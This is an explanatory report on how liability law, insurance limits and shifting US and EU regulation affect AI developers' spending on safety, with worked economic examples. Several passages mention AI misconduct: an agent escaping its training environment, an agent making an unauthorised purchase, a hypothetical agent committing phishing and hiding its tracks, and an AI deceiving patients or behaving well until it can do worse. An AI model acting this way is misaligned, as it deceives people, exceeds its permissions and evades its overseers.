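# How liability and unstable regulation affect AI developers' spending on safety

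## Legal exposure, changing rules and what counts as safety spending

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use some of their money, staff and computing power to make those models less likely to cause harm. They also face lawsuits, laws that are still taking shape, and the chance of an accident too large for any insurer to cover. Would these risks lead a developer that cared only about profit to invest in safety? The people who run real developers have other motives too, but the profit-only company is a useful test case because its behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions.

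### How harm becomes a cost

A company that seeks only profit takes harm into account when someone can make it pay. Victims can sue under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. This needs no new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone already has a general duty under tort law to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Regulators can also fine a company for breaking a safety rule, even if nobody was hurt.

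State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can also sue, and can ask for more than money. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing any model without independent approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Such an order would delay a developer, which may hurt a company racing its rivals more than paying damages would. However, the statute behind the motion provides for injunctions within the state, and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would have force beyond Florida (*Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, 2026).

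Developers can also lose customers when their products fail. In April 2025 a customer-service chatbot at Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, invented a policy of one device per subscription. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts that programmers cancelled in large numbers, and that the company apologised and paid refunds without any court being involved. Lawsuits can also drive customers away. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites research on other industries in which the damage litigation did to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay. If that holds for AI, court awards understate the harm a lawsuit does to a developer.

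### Negligence and strict liability

How much a developer should expect to pay depends partly on the rule a court applies. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of researchers who test a model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. The victims would have to show that a careful developer would have closed the hole.

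Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*). *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent picks phishing and identity theft as the easiest way to do this, and it covers its tracks. The user could not have known. A negligence claim against the developer could fail because the victims may be unable to name any precaution it skipped, but strict liability would still make the developer pay.

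According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only standard that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Product-liability law is stricter in some respects, but it covers only products, and courts have not settled whether software is one. They have usually treated standalone software as a service, though a federal trial court in Florida has classed a chatbot as a product.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much conduct negligence law fails to cover. Weil expects courts to ask narrow questions. After a car accident, a judge asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects a court to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model at all. Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, because courts have held that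 selling a drug can itself be negligent if the drug is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also searched for a developer that had answered a complaint about a dangerously misbehaving model by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

If Weil is right, a developer that cares only about profit will respond to a negligence rule by buying the precautions its competitors already use and keeping good records of them. Strict liability would give it a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no court has considered.

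Victims face two further hurdles to compensation. One is foreseeability. Courts generally excuse a defendant from injuries that it could not have foreseen. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes how language models make this test harder to apply. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new question, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. However, courts may require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that developers publicly warn about serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to claim they could not have foreseen it.

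The other hurdle is causation. A victim must first connect the injury to the model, and someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that AI played any role. The victim must then show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If a developer skipped a round of testing and its model later gave dangerous advice, the victim would have to show that the tests would have caught the problem and that the developer would then have changed the model or held it back. Weil regards this as a serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos, many of whom could not have shown which manufacturer was responsible. So the difficulty of proof probably lowers a developer's expected liability costs a good deal, but not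 to zero.

### Very large losses, shifting rules and shared shocks

A company's expected liability bill is roughly the chance of harm, times the chance that victims sue and win, times the sum the company can actually pay. The last term is a problem for tail liability, meaning legal responsibility for very unlikely but very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof, and past that point a bigger catastrophe costs the company nothing extra.

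Insurance might fill part of the gap, but Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

Regulatory volatility is how often and how unpredictably the rules change, as distinct from how strict they are. A law that required outside approval for every new model would be strict, but if it stayed the same for ten years, a developer could work out the cost and plan around it. A lenient regime that might turn harsh next spring is harder to plan for. In mid-2025, Weil was promoting a Rhode Island bill that would have made developers pay for some harms without proof of negligence, while a bill in the US House of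 Representatives contained a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation. A developer deciding what to spend that summer had to allow for both outcomes, and averaging them into "moderately strict" would have hidden that uncertainty.

Judges can create uncertainty without any new statute, since each state has its own tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI misuse much as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. Weil is less worried, because the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere and strict liability has no checklist of required precautions that could vary from state to state. This addresses the complaint about conflicting compliance rules, but companies must still guess which states will adopt strict liability, and when.

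Systemic instability is the chance that one event damages many AI companies, or the wider economy, at the same time. Anthropic says in its filing that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 2026). A developer's own precautions do little to protect it from the effects of a rival's accident.

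### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means money, staff, computing power or delay that a developer accepts in order to make harm from its models less likely or less severe. In practice it includes:

- research on getting models to do what people intend (alignment) and on understanding how they work inside (interpretability)
- testing before release, including red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
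- monitoring models in use and blocking dangerous requests
- security, especially for a model's weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy
- releasing a model later, to fewer people, or never

Delay can be a real cost, but it is the hardest of these to count because accounts don't record revenue that a company never received. Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to put off or give up business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026).

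Legal exposure does not increase every kind of safety spending. A developer that tests for dangers can cite this in court as evidence of diligence, but Ramakrishnan observes that the results may also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Monitoring raises a similar problem. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but if it publishes the weights, the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker used. A developer can therefore be harder to sue if it chooses the riskier form of release, although a jury might count that choice as negligence.

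Who benefits from a safety measure matters as much as what it costs. Some safety measures simply make a better product. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, and customers don't want an agent that does that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models one AI provider selling to several competing firms. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations loses money, so it will pay more for a safer model. In this model, the provider has a reason to invest in safety even if it bears no liability or reputational damage. It may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the gain.

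People outside the transaction have no such leverage. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a woman who has never used it, she has no subscription to cancel. In cases of misuse, the paying customer may be the person the safeguard is meant to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this lack of leverage as an ordinary market failure, and adds that companies have the least reason to invest in preventing harm when it is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind one that prioritizes speed.

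Many measures serve both the public and the developer. Securing a model's weights protects the public from a thief, but it also protects the developer's most valuable trade secret, so a company that cared only about profit would still do a fair amount of it. Liability should therefore be judged by whether it leads developers to protect outsiders more than customer demand and self-interest already would.

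### Who decides

The profit-only company is a simplification, so it matters who makes these choices. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company goes public, through a single special share, and that a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Public investors will share in the profits but won't have the final say on shareholder votes or control of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other people's interests against those of shareholders. The company states in its filing that this may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

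A board with formal control of a company can still give way under pressure. OpenAI's board, which had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024) reports that he returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity.

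Lenders have no vote, but they must be paid on time. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) notes the company's warning that slow growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. These fixed costs and debt payments make a long safety delay harder to afford. Insurers can charge careless companies more or require precautions, but only if they offer cover.

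### What the evidence can show

Nobody has directly measured how much legal pressure improves safety. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted a panel of 24 experts because the effect of legal and policy measures on catastrophic risk was uncertain. The rest of the evidence is indirect.

Economic models show what follows from stated assumptions and are good at revealing incentives that intuition misses, but they cannot establish whether those assumptions fit reality. Tsoy's model, for instance, covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Experiments can isolate the effect of a liability rule, but the stakes are small and the participants do not run AI companies. Past changes in liability law provide evidence from real firms with real money at stake, but in industries where damages from an accident rarely threatened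 to exceed the company's assets.

Company disclosures draw on inside knowledge, and misleading investors is risky, but the lawyers who help write them have every reason to list whatever might go wrong. Even allowing for that, Anthropic's risk factors are long, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38. A warning about a danger does not prove that the company spends money to prevent it, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

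Insurers and investors risk their own money on their judgments. However, an insurer may refuse coverage more because it lacks data or capital than because it thinks the danger is high. Share prices can reflect an expected lawsuit or a new law, but they are nearly useless for assessing the risk of the very worst outcomes because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

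The most direct evidence is what developers did after lawsuits and new rules, but timing can mislead. On the Friday before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. It had stopped after one of its agents got out of a training environment and reached a public chatbot, but someone who knew only that the announcement and the motion came within a few days of each other might credit the motion with the pause. Florida's original lawsuit was already three months old by then, and the dates don't show whether it made the company quicker to stop.

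## Economic models of liability and care

The standard economic model of accidents treats safety as something a company buys until the next dollar stops paying for itself. Each year the company picks the safety budget, s, that minimises

s + q · p(s) · min(H, W)

The first term is the safety budget, and the rest is what the company expects to pay for accidents. The yearly chance of an accident, p(s), falls as the budget grows, and q is the chance that a court holds the company liable for an accident. H is the harm and W is the most the company can pay, so a liable company pays the smaller of the two, min(H, W).

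If the company is certain to be liable and can afford the damages, it weighs the whole harm against the cost of preventing it. The safety budget that minimizes the company's total costs is then also best for society. If the probability of liability (q) falls, or the company's wealth (W) drops below the harm (H), the company spends less on safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and each $69 million of yearly safety spending halves that chance. The chance at yearly spending s is then p(s) = 0.1% × exp(−s/$100m). These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the incentive to spend on safety can shrink.

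For a developer that would have to pay the full $1 trillion in damages, the first dollar of safety spending saves $10 in expected damages. Later dollars save less, and the developer stops at about $230 million, when the next dollar would save only $1. If the developer is worth only $200 billion, the first dollar saves it $2, and it stops at about $69 million. If its victims also have only a 50% chance of winning in court, the first dollar saves it only $1, so it spends nothing.

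| Developer's position | Yearly safety budget | Chance of catastrophe left, per year | Expected harm left, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $1 trillion, certain to be liable | $230m | 0.01% | $100m |
| Can pay $200bn, certain to be liable | $69m | 0.05% | $500m |
| Can pay $200bn, even chance of being liable | $0 | 0.1% | $1bn |

In the bottom row, the developer spends $230 million a year less on safety than in the top row, and the rest of the world bears $900 million more in expected harm.

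The zero budget depends on how much each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk. If safety were ten times cheaper, so that $6.9 million halved the risk, the three budgets would be $46 million, $30 million and $23 million. Even the developer with the weakest incentive would then cut the risk tenfold. If safety were ten times more expensive, a fully liable developer would spend nothing, which would be the right amount by the model's standard. Weak liability may therefore be enough to get a developer to fix a security hole when the fix is cheap, but not to delay releasing a profitable AI system for a year.

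Economists have often used "judgment-proof" both for injurers who can't pay and for injurers who escape liability. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two problems, which have different remedies. If a developer loses only half the cases it should lose, courts could in principle double the damages in the cases it does lose. This works for small accidents but has no effect on a developer that one ordinary award would bankrupt.

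### What a judgment-proof company does

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) proved that under strict liability, an injurer takes no care if its assets are below a threshold, and that above the threshold its care rises with its assets.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to do something dangerous at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The $200 billion developer faces a similar choice. Its safety budget and expected damages come to about $169 million a year, so it would release a model that earned $300 million a year. But that model shouldn't be on the market, because even with the ideal safety budget, it would cost society $330 million a year in precautions and expected harm.

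Shavell found that the shortfall in care is less severe under negligence. Under strict liability, taking more care only makes a payout less likely, whereas under negligence a company that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose courts require the ideal budget of $230 million. A developer worth $400 billion would comply, because ignoring the standard would cost it about $239 million a year in precautions and expected damages. Under strict liability, it would spend only $139 million on precautions. The $200 billion developer would ignore the standard, because doing so would cost it only $169 million. It would spend $69 million on precautions under either rule. In this example, developers would comply with the negligence standard only if they were worth more than about $370 billion.

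Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Spending money differs from making an effort partly because a company that may go bankrupt effectively gets a discount on precautions, because some of the money it spends would otherwise have gone to its victims. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this discount matters little for rare accidents. At a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, it is worth about a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

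### How much the largest developers can lose

Trout tested whether frontier developers are judgment-proof in practice by asking which of them could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could, since each had assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025, was a borderline case because it lacked the cash and would have had to raise it from investors, who might have been scared off. Trout gave valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $80 billion for xAI. The start-up valuations are now badly out of date, but the same test can be applied to current figures.

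A developer can lose roughly its whole market value to liability, not just its cash. A company that owes more than it has in the bank can sell new shares or borrow against future revenue. If it goes bankrupt, its creditors, including the people it injured, can take over the business or the proceeds of selling it, and the shareholders lose everything. So a developer with $10 billion in cash and a market value of $200 billion has about $200 billion at stake. In the example, a developer worth $2 trillion would behave as if it were fully liable. The largest developers may therefore be much less judgment-proof than one would conclude from their cash alone.

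The disaster itself might destroy much of that value. Trout notes that the start-ups' worth lies mostly in algorithms, know-how and staff, and that California doesn't enforce contracts that bar staff from leaving for a competitor. Victims would then have little left to claim, but the developer's incentive to spend on safety would weaken less, because shareholders lose the money either way. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out half of the $200 billion developer's value whatever a court decided. With a 50% chance of losing in court, the developer's expected loss from the catastrophe would be $150 billion instead of $100 billion, and it would spend about $41 million on safety instead of nothing. The extra spending would be due to the market loss rather than liability, since the developer would lose that half even if no victim could sue.

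A rich parent company can also reduce its exposure to liability by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make a parent pay for its subsidiary's wrongs, which Shavell lists as a possible remedy. For a developer inside a larger group, W could be the value of the subsidiary or of the whole group, depending on whether a court would make the parent pay.

Trout doubts that the cap on liability matters much, and suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, and both sums are small compared with a trillion-dollar harm. The better objection is that the simple model includes only a company's present assets and leaves out its future profits and its founders' goals other than money. Using market value for W partly fixes this, because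 a share price already includes the profits investors expect, but the model still leaves out the founders' other goals.

Liability gives an AI developer no direct incentive to prevent extinction, however wealthy the developer is. If everyone is dead, nobody can sue and no court can hear the case, so q is zero and the liability term disappears. Weil says the same of disasters that leave people alive but destroy the legal system. The developer's owners want to survive, but they have that motive without liability law. Liability could still help indirectly. Trout expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

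### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which compensation would not be feasible. To address the cap, Weil proposes making developers pay before such a disaster happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been such a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer ran.

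In Weil's illustration, a drug company tells an AI system to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Those patients can sue for their injuries. But neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. The punitive award would be based on the risk of that greater harm.

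The worked example shows how this might restore the incentive. The $200 billion developer can pay a fifth of the trillion-dollar harm, which leaves $800 billion uncovered. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, charging an extra $800 million for each near miss would cover that shortfall on average. The developer can afford that charge, and its best budget for precautions returns to $230 million, provided they prevent near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion.

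How well punitive damages work then depends on how many near misses occur per catastrophe. With only ten, each award would have to be $80 billion, and three awards would bankrupt the developer. According to Weil, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider having a regulator approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

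Courts would also have to estimate how close a small incident came to becoming a huge one, and Weil acknowledges that nobody yet has good methods for this. If a court underestimated the danger tenfold and awarded $80 million per near miss instead of $800 million, the developer's budget would fall from $230 million to about $103 million. Current US law is also an obstacle because it greatly limits punitive damages, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes.

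A harder objection is that developers might remove the warning signs of a danger without reducing the danger itself. A developer that pays for every visible act of deception has a reason to train its models out of the kind of deception people notice. Weil accepts this in the same post, and wants the size of the award to depend heavily on whether preventing that type of small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Under that rule, a developer would pay little for embarrassing errors unrelated to catastrophic risk. But a court would have to know which precautions reduce the deeper risk, and if anyone knew that reliably, a regulator could require those precautions.

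### Strict liability or a better standard of care

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability. Strict liability has its biggest advantage over negligence when established safety techniques aren't good enough. A developer might apply every known safeguard to a model that can help build a biological weapon and still leave the public in danger. It may then be more responsible to wait for better methods, but Weil expects negligence courts to review cases too narrowly to consider whether the developer should have waited.

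If Weil is right about the courts, and the precautions they look for cost only $50 million a year, even a developer that could pay the full trillion dollars would buy only those precautions. That would leave a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 0.06%. Strict liability would raise the developer's spending to $230 million a year and lower the chance to 0.01%.

A demanding negligence standard may work better than strict liability for a developer that can't pay in full. Under strict liability, the $200 billion developer spends only $69 million a year on safety. If a court set the negligence standard at $150 million, the developer would meet it, because falling short would cost it $169 million. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how rich developers are compared with the harm they might do, and on whether courts can set a standard well above current practice.

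Courts have sometimes found companies negligent even when they followed common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case over a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs went without one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The case is good evidence that companies can't avoid liability just by copying one another. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the tug's owner could have bought a radio. If the missing precaution is a technique nobody has invented, the victims can fault only the decision to release the model.

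Under negligence, a careful company also does not pay for the harm that remains. In the example, a developer that meets a $230 million standard would release any model that earned more than that, even though the model costs society $330 million. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay would have to cover the remaining harm too. Weil uses the same reasoning to answer the worry about innovation, arguing that liability slows a model down only when its expected harm starts to rival its benefits, which is when society should want it slowed.

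Shavell considered several other remedies, each with a drawback:

- A minimum level of assets would keep thinly funded companies out, but it would also exclude some that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to cause. Shavell imagines a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. A rule that demanded $2 million in assets would turn away owners willing to pay the $100,000.
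- Compulsory insurance would turn a remote loss into a regular premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe precautions and to weaken it when they can't.
- Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, though prison is expensive for society.
- Safety regulation works however poor the company is, but only as well as the regulator understands the danger. It also leaves the company free to ignore any harm that remains once it has complied.

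Some proposals would also make rival developers share whatever the responsible company can't pay.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on liability rather than regulation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem. The model gives some support to each side. Liability draws on what developers know about their own systems, which regulators often don't, but it weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the developer can pay. Weil hasn't relied on lawsuits alone. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a February talk lists insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

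### Who pays in the supply chain

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer is the only company involved. In practice, developers often sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products on them, and the law could hold either the developer or those businesses liable for harm.

In Tsoy's model of one provider and several clients, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each client separately. The clients add their own safety training and compete for customers. At the start, only the clients pay for accidents, so the provider profits from safety only through higher fees.

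Those fees may not cover the cost of work that is worth doing. Suppose $1 million of safety work would save the clients $1.5 million in total, and the provider can collect half of that in fees. The provider would spend $1 million to earn $750,000, so it would not do the work. The clients would gain by paying for it jointly, but each bargains alone. By contrast, competition generally leads the clients to spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

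Tsoy finds that the effect of making the provider liable by law depends on whether the liability is new. If a regulator moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match. Safety spending and profits do not change, because the provider and clients were already bargaining over the same total cost of accidents.

New liability for harm that neither side was paying for affects safety spending in two opposing ways. It raises the cost of each avoidable accident, which encourages spending on safety. It also lowers profitability and so shrinks the market, which gives everyone less reason to invest. In Tsoy's formulas, the incentive to invest depends on the profit margin multiplied by the accident costs that safety work can remove. If new liability doubles those costs and leaves the margin unchanged, the incentive doubles. If it also cuts the margin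 by three-fifths, the incentive falls by a fifth. Liability for accidents that no amount of training could prevent is therefore the most likely to reduce safety spending, because it cuts the margin without adding to the costs that safety work can remove.

Harm to outsiders is often new liability in this sense, since neither the developer nor its clients may currently be paying for it. A developer's ability to pass costs on to its customers therefore does not prove that liability fails. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and sets no limit on what a company can pay, so it is a poor guide to a trillion-dollar disaster.

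In Tsoy's model, clients know how much the provider has spent on safety when they negotiate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) assumes that clients can't see this spending, which changes the result. In its model, a professional such as an engineer must decide whether to go ahead with a risky bridge design that an AI system has recommended. The engineer can pay to check the system's work, which catches some of its hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate than the freely available technology would make it.

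If the engineer is liable for harm to third parties, the engineer checks the work exactly when checking is worth the cost. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the engineer can follow the AI's recommendation without checking it and leave the developer to pay for any harm. The engineer's concern for reputation only partly prevents this.

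Better checking by users can make the AI system itself worse. When a user's checks catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer gains 80% less from preventing them, so it invests less in prevention.

De Chiara and colleagues find that whether the user or the developer should be liable depends on how accurate the technology already is. In a middle range of accuracy, where human checks are still valuable, it can be best to make the user liable. Once the technology is accurate enough, users don't check it regardless of who is liable, and developer liability is better because it at least leads the developer to invest. If that is right, the case for developer liability gets stronger as models improve and people stop reviewing each step an AI agent takes. A legislature could also divide liability between the two, but each would then have a weaker incentive than under full liability. Or it could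 make the developer pay only when the user had checked, but users would then check too much, and courts would need proof that they had checked.

A developer may choose to accept liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI tools produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to preventing infringements, since it will have to pay for them.

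If users could see how accurate a system was, making them liable would give the best result on both sides, because the developer could charge for every improvement. Independent testing that customers trusted might therefore partly replace developer liability, except for catastrophes. De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable pays in full, but a user such as an engineering firm that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would run out of money long before the developer did. They cite Hay and Spier's earlier finding that it may be desirable to make manufacturers cover whatever their users can't pay.

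### Racing for market share

When a developer is racing competitors, spending on safety also loses it customers, because it diverts researchers and computers from building a better model. If each dollar spent on safety loses another dollar of business, the cost of safety doubles, which has the same effect on the safety budget as halving the chance of losing in court. In the worked example, the fully liable developer then cuts its budget from $230 million to $161 million, and the $200 billion developer cuts its budget from $69 million to nothing.

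Trout estimates that OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 was about 75 times its last annual revenue, so investors were paying mostly for a market that didn't exist yet. A developer that looked likely to miss out on that market could lose much of its value even if it had harmed no one.

A race between AI developers doesn't reduce the safety work that wins customers. Trout expects developers to spend heavily on stopping hallucinations but to neglect rare catastrophes, because preventing those doesn't win customers. A race may therefore make products more dependable but reduce protection against the worst outcomes. This difference wouldn't be visible in a developer's total safety budget, which combines both kinds of work.

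Start-ups have an additional reason to neglect rare disasters. Trout argues that for many of them the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind, since a company that burns cash quickly must keep its investors' confidence. The example suggests that even a small increase in the risk of collapse could outweigh the incentive that liability creates. Spending $69 million on safety saves the $200 billion developer $100 million in expected damages, a net gain of $31 million. If that spending, or the delay it involved, raised the developer's chance of collapse by just 0.02 percentage points, the expected loss would be $40 million and the safety work would no longer be worthwhile for the developer.

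Liability would ease this pressure if it bound every developer equally, because rivals would have to slow down too. But a developer with little to lose can skip precautions that a richer competitor has to buy, and may take its customers. Weil also warns that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for injuring people in countries with strict rules, but courts there may struggle to collect if the developer has few assets within their reach.

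If a developer finds a better way to control its models and rivals copy it, the public benefits from all the safer models, but the developer saves only on its own expected damages. Weil concedes that developers would therefore probably underinvest in safety research even if they expected to pay for all the harm their systems caused, and suggests prizes and government subsidies to make up the shortfall.

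## Economic models of changing regulation

The liability models above assume that a developer knows which rules it will face. Lawmakers have changed direction several times since 2024, so a developer planning its safety budget has had to guess:

- In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have let the state sue developers of the largest models that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.
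- In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims.
- In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of overriding state law then failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).
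- In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.
- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Eight days later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's own frontier AI law (Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) gives both dates).
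- In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering making developers get government clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.
- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports.
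- In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).
- In November 2026, Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they were stricter than the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
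- By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws.

In December 2025, developers had reason to expect that the federal government would override state rules, but a year later they had to consider that it might add its own rules to them.

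Some requirements have been much more stable than others. The California, New York and Illinois laws share one template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, despite sharp political shifts. So a developer can be fairly sure that it will have to publish a framework and report incidents, but much less sure whether it will need permission to release a model or have to pay when a customer misuses one.

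The fines in the state laws are small relative to large developers' revenue. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue. OpenAI took in roughly $4 billion in 2024, when it was far smaller than it is now, which is about $3 million every seven hours.

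Whether Congress lets the government suspend AI development matters far more to a developer's safety budget than the exact level of fines. A developer that cared only about profit would not spend $100 million to avoid a $3 million fine, but it might do so to avoid an order to stop work. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If a model earned $6 billion a year, a one-month suspension would cost $500 million in revenue.

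### The option to wait

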